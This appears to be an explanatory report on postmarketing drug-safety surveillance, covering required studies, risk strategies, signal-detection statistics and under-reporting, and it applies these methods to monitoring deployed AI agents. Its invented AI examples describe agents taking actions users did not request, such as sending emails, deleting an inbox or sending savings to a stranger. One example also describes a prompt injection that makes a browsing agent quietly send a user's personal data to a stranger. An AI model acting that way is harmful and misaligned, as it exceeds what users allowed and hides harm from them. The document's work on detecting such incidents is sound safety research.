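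*Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a much more favourable result from Siebert and colleagues, who found that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials (86%) for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. But the FDA has set an average of 299 requirements a year since fiscal 2018, so these trials are a small part of the total. Companies had published results from 75% of the completed safety trials, compared with 94% of the efficacy trials. Doctors may therefore be less likely to see the findings that matter most for safety.

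The FDA has made progress with older studies. Its main drug centre had 1,553 open studies when the 2007 law took effect. By the end of 2024, companies had fulfilled their obligations for 1,119 of them, and 28 remained open. The FDA had released companies from the other 406, about a quarter of the total, so the 98% closure rate overstates how much evidence the studies produced.

Required studies have run late in Europe too. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* looked at cancer drugs a median of 7.25 years after approval and checked the clinical studies that regulators had required for them. Half of the EU approvals had met all their obligations, only one of them on time, and the other half were all behind schedule. In the US, 13 of 17 had met their obligations, 5 of them on time.

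Even a finished study may not answer the question that prompted it. *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (Vermeer et al., 2014) followed the EU plans for 48 new medicines. The plans initially listed more than 600 safety concerns, about three-quarters of which were potential risks or missing information. Five years after approval, only 20.7% of these uncertainties had been resolved, and the companies had added new ones at a similar rate.

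Niels Vermeer told World Pharmaceuticals, a trade magazine, that he had expected a higher figure. He said that five years may be too short to study harms such as cancer, and that companies may have added new findings to the product information while still listing the concern as an uncertainty in the plan. The 20.7% figure is not a good result under either explanation, but it may understate what companies had learned.

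### Warnings and restrictions

*FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), a report by the Inspector General of the US health department, reviewed the FDA's assessments of 49 risk strategies. The FDA had concluded that 7 met all their goals and 21 did not, and it could not tell whether most of the others had. The results were worst for the strictest strategies, which restrict access to the drug.

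| Main measure | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA reached no conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on access | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Communication with doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All strategies | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

These results are weak evidence of how many patients the strategies protected. Many goals concerned what patients and doctors knew, and poor awareness of the risks was the most common reason for missing them. A strategy could miss its goals because patients did badly in a survey, even if their doctors were prescribing the drug safely, or meet them despite unsafe prescribing.

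The surveys were often weak. The FDA had found that some used samples too small to support a conclusion, or questioned whoever was easiest to reach. Almost half of the companies' assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested. Of 22 deficiencies that FDA reviewers had found in earlier assessments, 19 were still present in the next ones.

The law required the FDA to evaluate the access restrictions for at least one drug every year, but by the end of 2011 it had fully evaluated them for only one, isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. In that evaluation, the FDA had no data on how people used the drug before the restrictions began, and could not separate the effects of the restrictions from other changes in use.

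Evidence on simpler measures, such as changes to safety labels, is also incomplete. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019) reviewed research on these changes and held an expert workshop, where the discussion pointed to a need for more studies of how they affect public health. Such evidence matters because safety measures have drawbacks, as clozapine's programme did.

### The missing comparison group

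None of these studies can show how much harm would have occurred without the plans. Vermeer acknowledged that his team could not compare its result with earlier practice, because before the EU introduced its plans in 2005, nobody had systematically recorded the uncertainties at approval. Comparing harms before and after 2005 would not isolate the plans' effect either, since health records, reporting systems and the medicines themselves changed over the same period.

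Comparing drugs that have a strict programme with drugs that don't would also be misleading. The FDA imposes the strictest programmes on the most dangerous drugs, so patients taking those drugs could have more injuries even if every programme worked. Counting newly discovered harms would be no better, because a successful plan should lead a company to find more harms at first and later reduce the number of patients who suffer them.

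Researchers have come closer to a comparison for the studies than for the safety measures. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* examined drugs that the FDA had approved without requiring or agreeing on further clinical studies. Mezher (2019) reported in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* that companies rarely ran trials of these drugs for their first approved use. This suggests that requirements lead to studies that companies would not otherwise do. But the FDA may have asked for no studies because these drugs left fewer open questions, which may explain some of the difference.

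A required study can also lack a comparison group of its own. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies that followed only people taking the medicine under study. These studies could count the patients who had an adverse event, but could not show how many would have had one without the medicine.

An AI company could test a safety measure the way it might test a new feature, for example by showing a payment warning to a randomly chosen half of its users. It could then compare the two groups instead of inferring the warning's effect from a survey of whether people remembered reading it. If the harm is dangerous, though, it might be wrong to leave half of the users without the warning.

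Defenders of the medical plans argue that the plans make failures visible. Vermeer, who also assesses drug safety for the Dutch regulator, said the plans made it possible for the first time to track uncertainties after approval. Woloshin and colleagues, despite their criticism, credited the FDA with clearing much of its old backlog, setting deadlines and creating a public database of open studies. Their analysis relied on the FDA's public records. This visibility is a benefit, but it is not evidence that patients suffered less harm.

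The argument that plans make promises enforceable is weaker, at least in the US. Ten years after the 2007 law, Woloshin and colleagues knew of no case in which the FDA had fined a company over a required study. The agency said it first gave companies a chance to correct problems. Mezher searched warning letters since 2012 and found only one relevant letter, sent to Merck for missing deadlines in a study of its diabetes drugs. Companies also failed to submit 101 of the 750 annual progress reports due in fiscal 2024. The Inspector General found that the FDA could not penalise a company for omitting information the agency had requested to judge whether a risk strategy worked, and recommended that the FDA ask Congress for that power.

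## How is a safety signal found in voluntary reports?

A spontaneous report is an account of a suspected harm that a patient, doctor or anyone else submits outside a study. One report rarely proves anything, but case reports were the best available evidence against most of the withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues examined. Regulators collect these reports in large databases, such as the EU's EudraVigilance, and search them for patterns. In the US, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for vaccines, and the FDA also collects reports on other medicines.

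### Receiving, coding and merging reports

A usable report describes a suspected reaction to a suspected medicine and comes from an identifiable person about an identifiable patient. Companies receive many reports directly, and in the EU they must pass the serious ones on to regulators within 15 days. The US sets the same limit for reactions that are both serious and missing from the drug's label.

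Trained staff then translate the report into standard terms. If one patient writes that the room was spinning and another that she felt giddy, a computer can count them together only if both reports carry the same label. Regulators use MedDRA, an international dictionary that arranges medical terms in levels, from whole organ systems down to precise wordings. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours screening at the second most precise level, because broader categories can hide a real problem among unrelated complaints, while narrower ones spread reports of the same problem across several labels, each with too few to notice.

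Some terms are hard to tell apart even at the right level. Under EMA's test, analysts may treat two terms as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient, without a specialist's opinion, could not reasonably be expected to choose between them.

The same case often arrives more than once, because the patient, the doctor and the company may each report it. Staff look for reports that match on age, sex, dates, medicine and reaction, and merge them. In 2017 EMA issued guidance on duplicates that built on an older guideline, according to its *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025). In July 2025 it added guidance on masking personal data in reports. Masking can make duplicates harder to find, because the details that reveal a duplicate may also identify a patient.

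### Comparing shares of reports

A large database receives more reports than staff can read one by one, so software picks out combinations of medicine and reaction that deserve a closer look. For each combination, it sorts all the reports into four groups:

| | Reaction of interest | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine of interest | *a* | *b* |
| All other medicines | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the reaction's share of reports for this medicine with its share for all the others:

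PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

A PRR of 1 means the reaction makes up the same share of this medicine's reports as of other medicines' reports. The reporting odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, serves the same purpose and has almost the same value when the reaction makes up a small share of reports. Both measures assume that other medicines' reports show roughly how often the reaction would be reported if this medicine did not cause it.

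Evans, Waller and Davis developed the PRR on the UK's database in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). For a signal, they required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if the medicine and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a value above 4 a little less than 5% of the time.

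Evans and colleagues tried these thresholds on the 15 newly marketed UK drugs with the most reports and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% were probably due to the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. The known side effects took up reviewers' time, but they showed that the method could find real reactions. The study could not show how many real reactions the method had missed.

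An extreme example comes from Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*. Rifabutin is an antibiotic that doctors gave to people with advanced HIV to prevent a bacterial infection. Of 55 reports about it, 41 described uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. For all other drugs, the figure was 754 of 592,712. The PRR is

(41/55) / (754/592,712) ≈ 586

A reviewer can notice 41 reports out of 55 without a formula. Doctors had also described the problem in a medical journal by 1994, according to the references in a notice from the FDA and CDC. The calculation is more useful for the thousands of combinations where the excess is too small to notice by eye.

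### Why small counts need shrinking

Ratios of actual to expected reports are unreliable when the expected number for a combination is very small. Grieve compares one report where analysts expected 0.01 with 100 reports where they expected 1. Both counts are 100 times the expected number, but the single report could easily be a coincidence or a coding mistake.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that the medicine and the reaction are probably unrelated, then letting the reports change that view. One common measure is the information component (IC). If *N* is the total number of reports, the expected number for the combination is

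*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N*

and

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the database contains as many reports as expected. Each additional point represents a doubling.

The added halves pull the ratio towards 1. With a little algebra, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes a weighted average of the observed ratio and 1:

(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5) = *w*(*a*/*E*) + (1 − *w*), where *w* = *E*/(*E* + 0.5)

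For Grieve's single report, *w* is about 0.02, so the estimate falls from 100 to 2.9. For the 100 reports, *w* is 0.67 and the estimate is still 67. Because the expected number of reports for rifabutin was only 0.07, its ratio of observed to expected reports falls from 556 to 72, which is still an obvious excess.

Shrinking matters because a database contains a huge number of combinations, and many of the highest raw ratios will be flukes with an expected count close to zero. A reviewer who started at the top of the list would waste time on them. But shrinking can also delay an alert about a real harm from a new product with few reports. According to Grieve, the FDA, the UK regulator and the World Health Organization's monitoring centre have all adopted Bayesian methods. One version estimates the starting assumption from the whole database instead of fixing it in advance.

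The choice of formula matters less than the choice of threshold. EMA warns that low thresholds produce more alerts than staff can check, while high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real reactions. It notes that analysts often use the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, which drops when there are few reports. They may miss real reactions if they require that lower end to be well above 1, since some medicines raise a risk only modestly. To reduce false alarms, EMA prefers raising the minimum number of reports to raising the minimum ratio.

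### An invented case

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 user reports about its assistant (all numbers here are invented). Of the 400 reports about web browsing, 12 describe an action the user had not requested, such as sending an email. Of the 9,600 reports about other features, 60 describe such an action.

| | Unrequested action | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 12 | 388 | 400 |
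| Other features | 60 | 9,540 | 9,600 |
| Total | 72 | 9,928 | 10,000 |

The measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | (12/400) / (60/9,600) | 4.8 |
| Reporting odds ratio | (12 × 9,540) / (388 × 60) | 4.9 |
| Expected reports, *E* | 400 × 72 / 10,000 | 2.88 |
| Information component | log₂(12.5/3.38) | 1.9 |
| Chi-squared | from the four counts | about 30 |

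The result meets all three of Evans and colleagues' thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for the PRR runs from about 2.6 to 8.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the reports are independent. The company should read the 12 reports closely and try to reproduce what happened.

But the company can't conclude that browsing is more dangerous than its other features. If users had 20 million browsing sessions and 100 million sessions with other features, reports of unrequested actions would be equally common in both groups, at 0.6 per million sessions. The PRR would still be 4.8, because browsing users sent fewer reports of everything else per session.

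The ratio can also miss a real danger. If an update doubled every kind of harm in browsing, all the browsing reports might double too. Unrequested actions would still make up 3% of them, and the PRR would not change. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods, warns against using them to infer cause or calculate how common a harm is, since this can lead to unjustified alarm. Still, EMA cites research showing that the ratios correlate with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies.

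The comparison group in this example is also poor. Some of the other features only write text and can't send an email, so almost any feature that acts would look bad beside them. Comparing browsing with other features that can act, such as a coding agent, would be fairer. Drug analysts face a similar problem when a medicine's users are already prone to the reaction because of their disease. According to EMA, analysing groups of reports separately in large international databases, for example by age or region, has worked better than analysing them all together.

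### How the reports can mislead

Even if the assistant behaves exactly as before, the PRR can change because of who reports and what else is in the database:

| What happens to the reports | Browsing | Other features | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 400 | 60 of 9,600 | 4.8 |
| A news story prompts 20 more reports of unrequested browsing actions | 32 of 420 | 60 of 9,600 | 12.2 |
| General publicity doubles every kind of browsing report | 24 of 800 | 60 of 9,600 | 4.8 |
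| Ten of the 12 reports turn out to describe one incident | 3 of 391 | 60 of 9,600 | 1.2 |
| A fault in another feature adds 300 reports of unrequested actions | 12 of 400 | 360 of 9,900 | 0.8 |

Publicity distorts the PRR most when it concerns one harm, because people then report cases of that harm that they would otherwise have ignored. General attention to a product distorts the ratio less if it raises all kinds of report equally.

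Novelty has a similar effect, because people are more likely to report problems with a new product and the number of users may also be rising quickly. A simple count of reports would therefore make most new products look alarming. Grieve notes that comparing shares may remove some of this bias. The comparison can't remove all of it, because early users of a browsing agent may give it stranger tasks, or watch it more closely, than later users do.

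Duplicate reports are a particular problem for AI products because screenshots can spread widely. If one user posts about a deleted inbox, dozens of people who only saw the post may report it.

In the last row of the table, the other feature's fault hides the browsing problem, an effect that drug analysts call masking. They can recalculate the ratio without the product responsible for most of the reports, but they first need to suspect masking.

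These calculations all omit unreported harms, which for medicines are the large majority. They also can't show what share of users were harmed, because the database contains only people who reported a problem.

Companies can also watch for sudden jumps in the total number of reports about a product. EMA suggests this for problems that appear at a particular time, such as a manufacturing fault, and a bad software update would be a similar problem. But researchers have done little to test how well this method works, and a company that checks every day will eventually see a jump by chance.

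### From an alert to a decision

Once the software has raised an alert, people with medical training read the reports. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists what they should consider, including whether the reaction began after the patient took the medicine, whether it stopped when they stopped taking it and whether it returned when they took it again. They should also consider other possible causes, whether higher doses made the reaction worse and whether the product information already mentions it. If the evidence justifies further work, they also examine data from clinical trials, health records and published research.

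An AI company could often repeat the exposure more safely than a doctor can, by running the same request on a copy of the same web page with dummy accounts to see whether the agent misbehaves again. Failing to reproduce the problem would not rule it out, because the page may have changed and the model may give different answers to the same input.

Reviewers don't always wait for the statistics. EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA's *Signal management* explains that regulators pay special attention to reports of these conditions, regardless of the ratios. An AI company could keep a similar list. For example, a single credible report that an agent sent a user's savings to a stranger should be enough to start an investigation.

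In the EU, a company must notify the authorities of an urgent problem within three working days of recognising it as urgent. Less urgent signals take longer. After EMA or a national regulator decides that a signal deserves attention, an assigned expert or country has 30 days to decide whether it should go to EMA's safety committee. If the committee needs more data, it normally gives the company two months to supply the data and takes another two to assess it. The process can therefore take five months or more, though regulators can restrict a medicine before the process ends.

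The committee may find that no action is needed, or it may request another study, a new warning, a revised risk management plan or a formal review that could lead to the medicine's withdrawal. In October 2026, it took up a signal about human normal immunoglobulin, a treatment made from antibodies in donated blood, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026).

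Until August 2025, companies in an EU pilot covering a limited number of medicines had to screen EudraVigilance and notify regulators of the signals they found. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that every company with a medicine on the market must now monitor the database, but no longer has to send separate notifications. Companies instead report their findings in regular safety reviews or by applying to change the product information. They must still report urgent problems.

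Each organisation must record its decisions, the reasons for them and the dates. EMA also publishes the committee's agendas and recommendations, and a cumulative list of the signals the committee has discussed. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals from its own reports, and states that listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that the drug has the risk. Publishing unresolved signals may worry some patients, but it lets outsiders see how long the regulator takes to resolve them.

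### The Janssen vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended that the US pause use of Janssen's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. VAERS had received six reports of people with blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. All six were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one had died.

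The combination of clots and low platelets worried doctors more than the number of clots. These clots affect very roughly 1 person in 100,000 each year, so two or three cases might occur by chance in the two weeks after 6.8 million vaccinations. Clots with low platelets are much rarer. A week earlier, EMA had concluded that a similar condition was a very rare side effect of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors needed a warning quickly because heparin, a usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

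When the pause ended on 23 April, after ten days, investigators had confirmed 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses, all in women and three of them fatal. The reported rate was about 7 cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49, and 0.9 per million in older women. CDC estimated that a million doses given to the younger women would prevent about 300 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19, compared with 7 expected cases of the clotting condition. The agencies allowed vaccination to resume with a warning.

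Later evidence supported their concern. By March 2022, the FDA and CDC had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal. In May, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take a different one.

The system had found a harm that affected about 2 in every million people vaccinated. The main trial, in which about 22,000 people received the vaccine, was too small to measure such a rare harm. One similar case had occurred in the trial, but a single case was very hard to interpret. The investigation also depended on the number of doses given, which VAERS did not contain. Health authorities had that number, so they could turn a few reports into rates for each age group.

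The pause also had drawbacks. Clinics cancelled appointments, and some had been using the single-dose vaccine for people who were hard to reach twice, such as homeless people. In a poll later that month by KFF, a US health research organisation, 46% of adults were confident that the Janssen vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. US vaccinations began to fall at about the same time, but many of the most willing people had already had their first dose, so the pause may explain only part of the decline.

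The US could pause the vaccine partly because it had two others. An AI company is often in a similar position, since it can turn off browsing and leave the rest of the assistant running. A pause would do more harm to users who rely on the agent, including disabled people who find websites hard to use without it.

### What AI reports would need

An AI company would need to record the exact product version in each report, because it may change the model, its instructions or its safety filters without changing the product's name. The EU handles a similar problem with biological medicines by asking for the brand name and batch number in reports of suspected reactions. Software could fill in the version automatically, which would be more reliable than asking users.

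The report should also record which tool the agent was using, whether the agent was logged in to the user's accounts and whether the user had approved the action. The company would need these details to choose a fair comparison group.

Companies would also need a shared list of harm terms, and EMA's test for synonyms suggests how to write one. A user who finds that an agent sent a strange email usually can't tell whether it misunderstood the request or followed instructions hidden in a web page. The reporting form should therefore offer options that describe what happened, such as "message sent", "file deleted" or "payment made", and leave the cause to investigators.

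Finally, the reports should go into a public database that covers many companies. EMA notes that the range of products in a database affects how well screening works. A company with only its own reports can compare browsing with its other features but not with a rival's browser agent. A shared database would allow that comparison and let outsiders look for signals that a company had missed or ignored.

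Some AI incident reports would contain private emails or describe attacks that still work. Regulators can see everything in EudraVigilance, while companies can obtain the written accounts in other companies' reports if they need them for safety work and sign a confidentiality agreement. An AI database could set similar limits by publishing the counts and coded terms and giving approved researchers access to the full accounts.

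Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that existing AI incident databases mostly contain news events involving many different AI systems. Researchers can count these events by type, but can't learn enough from them about how one product behaves to find a safety signal.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI product report their experiences, and the organisation running the system combines the reports over time to find patterns. Certain patterns lead to action, such as a return to the product's previous version. People other than users can also submit reports. For example, a patient could report an error in notes written by a doctor's AI tool.

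Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS, where analysts look for unusual patterns, with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from such patterns. An AI company could similarly answer every complaint and still miss a common fault.

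They also argue that analysts should look for harms concentrated in particular groups. For example, they believe that analysing VAERS reports by age and sex from the start would have shown sooner that the extra risk of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination was mainly in younger men. For a browsing agent, the equivalent might be a fault that affects only people who use a screen reader.

The proposal leaves open who should run the system. The AI company knows when it changed the product and can fix it, but may ignore or hide bad results. A customer such as a hospital can't change the product, but can tell its staff when not to use it and press the supplier to fix it. An outside body can apply pressure through the media or the courts, but knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for auditing Uber that no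 longer exists.

They acknowledge that people may not bother to report, or may send false reports in an organised campaign. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so there is little evidence on how serious these problems would be. An outside body also could not calculate reporting rates unless the AI company told it how many people had used each version and tool. A public database would therefore be much more useful if companies had to publish those figures too.

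## How much harm goes unreported?

Most harm from medicines never reaches a regulator's database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the best-known estimate, drawn from 37 studies in 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found were missing from the spontaneous reporting system, so the reporting fraction, the share of harms reported, was 6%.

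To measure under-reporting, researchers need a fuller count of harms than the reports provide. They usually get one by searching a limited place intensively, such as a hospital ward. If they find 100 reactions and six of them are in the reporting database, under-reporting is 94%. The result depends on how hard they look, because a team that counts every mild headache will find more reactions, and probably a smaller share of them in the database.

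In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. Serious reactions were often missed too. In some studies of general practice, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in most of the hospital studies the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin blister and peel away, is hard to overlook, yet Canada's reporting programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) estimated from hospital discharge records that there had been 674 cases, so doctors had reported about 4%. The hospital code also covered other skin conditions, so the researchers had to estimate what share of the admissions were for this disease.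 Using burn centres' own counts instead, they found 250 cases, which would mean 10% were reported. The 10% figure is probably too high, because only 14 of the 22 centres reported any cases and some patients may have gone elsewhere.

The count that reports are measured against can also be incomplete. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared UK hospital admissions with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, the country's spontaneous reporting system. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of admissions. A figure above 100% means the reports included cases that hospitals had not recorded as caused by a medicine.

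The lowest estimates of the share of reactions that get reported come from studies that ask patients directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) covers glaucoma drops and artificial tears made by the researchers' own employer. Across Latin America, the company had received 75 reports about the glaucoma drops from 195 million daily doses sold. When staff telephoned 246 patients in Peru over 60 days, they found 94 reactions. Comparing the two rates per dose gives one report for roughly every 17,000 reactions. But all 94 reactions were mild, and most were eye irritation, which the product information already mentioned. Reactions missing from the product information made up 25% of the spontaneous reports but only 3% of the reactions found by telephone, so the reports were more useful to a regulator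 than the tiny fraction suggests.

At the other extreme, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites an Australian hospital study in which staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

| Harm | Source of the fuller count | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| Severe skin reactions, Australia | 81 patients at one centre | 72% |
| Antibiotic and similar anaphylaxis, Australia | 222 episodes at several hospitals | 44% |
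| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | Burn centres | 10% |
| All reactions, median of 37 studies | Intensive searches | 6% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | Hospital discharge records | 4% |
| Mostly eye irritation from glaucoma drops | Telephone calls to patients | 0.006% |

The 44% refers to reports to the hospitals' own systems, which are easier to reach than a national one. The spread is too wide to find a medicine's true number of harms by multiplying its reports by 17.

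### Why people stay silent

A doctor has to suspect a reaction before reporting it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* surveyed 132 professionals. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had recognised one. Some may have had no cases, but others probably mistook reactions for symptoms of disease. Even professionals who recognise a reaction may not report it. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, only 39 said they always did so.

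Doctors also decide whether a reaction is worth reporting. In one survey that Aung and colleagues cite, physicians' reasons for not reporting included that the reaction was already well known (76%), that it was trivial (71%) and that they were unsure of the cause (66%). The first two reasons are understandable, but the third defeats the purpose of the system, which is to collect suspicions. Other studies mention fear of litigation, lack of time and trouble finding the form.

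Patients often don't know that they can report side effects, or don't realise that a medicine caused their symptoms. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found such reasons in 10 of 13 studies, with shares ranging from 11% to 73%. Some patients thought that reporting was the doctor's job, that only safe medicines go on sale, or that the authorities would not respond. More educated people were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education, so reports may under-represent harms among less educated people.

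Training increases reporting, at least for a while. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled five randomised trials and found that training multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). Telephone calls may have had no effect. Workshops had the clearest effect, but it faded from an odds ratio of 17 after four months to about 3 after sixteen. In an Israeli trial, *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, a hospital that used posters, lectures and reminders had 74 times the reporting of the comparison hospitals during the campaign, but its reports then gradually declined.

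The evidence is weaker than these large effects suggest. Results varied widely across the pooled trials, and the Israeli campaign covered only one hospital. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, a summary of a 2024 Cochrane review, rates at least some of the review's evidence as low-certainty and notes that all the studies involved hospital staff.

A successful campaign also makes trends harder to interpret. Reports may triple after a company makes its report button more prominent, even if the product is no more dangerous than before, and may fall six months later because users have stopped noticing the button. The company should therefore record every change to its reporting form alongside its changes to the product.

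### How long before the first report?

The number of reports a company can expect is

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting fraction

Suppose an AI agent causes a particular kind of damage once in 100,000 sessions, and users report 6% of cases. The company deploying it can expect, on average, one report for about every 1.7 million sessions. Reports arrive irregularly, so it may wait much longer for one.

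By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one report requires about three expected reports, which takes

3 / (0.00001 × 0.06) = 5 million sessions

By then, the agent will have harmed about 50 users.

One report may not be enough to count as a signal. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases. If the expected number of reports is *λ* and the harms are independent, the chance of receiving fewer than three is e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 6.3. Reaching that expected number takes 10.5 million sessions and about 105 harms.

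| Share of harms reported | Sessions for a 95% chance of one report | Sessions for a 95% chance of three | Expected harms by that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | 630,000 | 6 |
| 18% | 1.7 million | 3.5 million | 35 |
| 6% | 5 million | 10.5 million | 105 |
| 2% | 15 million | 31 million | 315 |

The 6% reporting rate comes from medicine, and nobody has measured the rate for AI agents. It could be higher because software can offer a report button at the moment something goes wrong, or lower because no doctor or nurse is watching.

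A product with a million sessions a day would pass 5 million in less than a week. A pilot with 10,000 sessions a day would need about 500 days. A small pilot that relies on user reports therefore has little chance of finding a harm this rare.

Receiving no reports is also weak evidence of safety. After a million sessions, the agent would have harmed about ten people, and there would still be a 55% chance that the company had received no report. Estimating the number of harms from the number of reports is just as uncertain. Three reports would suggest 50 harms if 6% of harms are reported, but 17 if 18% are reported and 150 if 2% are.

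### Feedback from AI users

The nearest available evidence for AI is how often people use feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, they pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. The users in this second study had agreed to share their logs, so they may not be typical.

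People give more feedback on some products than on others. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a tool that reviews research papers voted on 2.5% of its comments. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 19% of conversations with a research chatbot. People trying out a research system may be more willing to rate it than people trying to finish their work.

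None of these figures measures the share of harms that get reported, because most of the sessions probably contained nothing to report. The two studies of assistants allow a rough comparison with other signs of dissatisfaction. Nam and colleagues' software classed about 7% of turns, or roughly 2,500, as negative in tone. The developers used the thumbs buttons on only about 200 turns, so the buttons would have caught at most 8% of the negative turns, even if every press had been a complaint about one of them.

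Hong and colleagues found 199 typed complaints and 187 dismissive replies alongside the 65 clicks of the dislike button. The clicks made up 14% of these open signs of dissatisfaction. Their share falls to 0.4% if the total also includes the 15,866 occasions when users skimmed an answer or repeated or rephrased a request. Many of those users may have had no complaint, so the choice of denominator matters as much here as it did for the Canadian skin reactions. These figures also measure dissatisfaction rather than harm, and someone who has lost money may try much harder to complain than someone annoyed by an answer.

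Few people seem to take complaints to a regulator. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that a US Federal Trade Commission database contained about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Without a count of the people who had reason to complain, we can't calculate a reporting fraction from this figure either.

Even people who want to report a problem may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they required different information and often did not share it. Reporters struggled to choose a system and often had to send the same report to several. Forms can also be an obstacle when they require details the reporter may not have at first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that questions such as how many users an incident harmed could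 be optional or wait for a follow-up.

A deployer could measure its own reporting fraction by asking a random sample of users, soon after a session, whether the agent had done anything they did not want, and then checking how many of those who said yes had already reported it. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions is too rare for such a survey, so the deployer would have to measure the fraction for a more common harm. The medical evidence suggests that it should not expect the fraction for the rare harm to be the same.

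### Harms that users never notice

A survey also can't find harms that users don't know about. Suppose a prompt injection makes a browsing agent send the user's address and recent orders to a stranger, and the agent then returns the train times the user asked for. The user has no reason to complain and may even press thumbs-up.

A wrong source can be just as hard to spot, because only a user who opens the cited page and reads it carefully will find that it doesn't support the agent's answer. Nam and colleagues similarly note of their own data that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect answer.

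In other cases, the harm falls on someone who isn't using the product. An agent might enter the wrong person's name in a complaint, or book the last appointment at a clinic and never cancel it. The person affected may not know that an AI was involved and won't have a report button. Dai and colleagues' proposal to accept reports from non-users would help only people who can tell that an AI contributed to the harm.

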